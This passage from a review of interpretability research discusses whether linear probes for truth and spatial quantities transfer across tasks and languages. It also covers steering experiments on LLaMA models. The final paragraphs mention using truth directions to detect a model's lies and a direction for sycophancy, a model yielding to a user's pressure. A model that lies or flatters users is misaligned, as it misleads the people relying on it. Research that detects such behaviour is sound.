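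This is weaker evidence of separate dimensions than the truth experiments provide. The three families require different quantities (relative position, heading and coordinates), so there is less reason to expect a common dimension. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, probes partly recovered relative position and coordinates in English ($R^2$ of 0.37 and 0.40). They did not recover heading, on which the model itself performed close to chance, so it may have had no heading dimension to share. The researchers also trained the autoencoders on whichever layers had worked best for each family, and different autoencoders can divide the same subspace into different latents. Training a position probe on one family and testing it on another would be a more direct check.

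An and colleagues also compared English, Chinese and Arabic versions of the tasks. The languages shared some latents when the researchers ranked latents by how often they were active, but far fewer when the ranking was by contribution to the answer.

### Does the network use the direction?

When a probe transfers, the same readout works in two settings, but the network may not use that readout. Later layers could ignore the probe's direction or rely on something else that correlates with it in both settings.

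Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2-13B used the directions their probes had found. They shifted the model's activity for false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far its answer moved from "false" towards its usual answer for true statements. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statements as true with its usual confidence. The test used Spanish translations.

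| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| "larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| likely and unlikely text, regardless of truth | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two types of probe classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects on the model. Logistic regression tilts a probe away from other features that vary in the data, which helps it detect truth but can move it away from the direction along which truth changes the activity. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the translations but less effective at changing the model's answers. The direction for likely text had a large effect even though probes trained on such text generally classified truth poorly.

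Ying and colleagues ran their own causal test on an 8B Llama model. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering the model along specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Steering along the general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability by a larger proportion.

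They suggest that general directions may be useful for detecting lies but not for changing behaviour. The test can't settle this because it used a single steering strength in one layer, the effects were small, and most of the specific directions came from the same kind of factual knowledge that the questions tested. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Steering the model while a self-described expert presses it to accept a wrong answer would test both directions more fairly.
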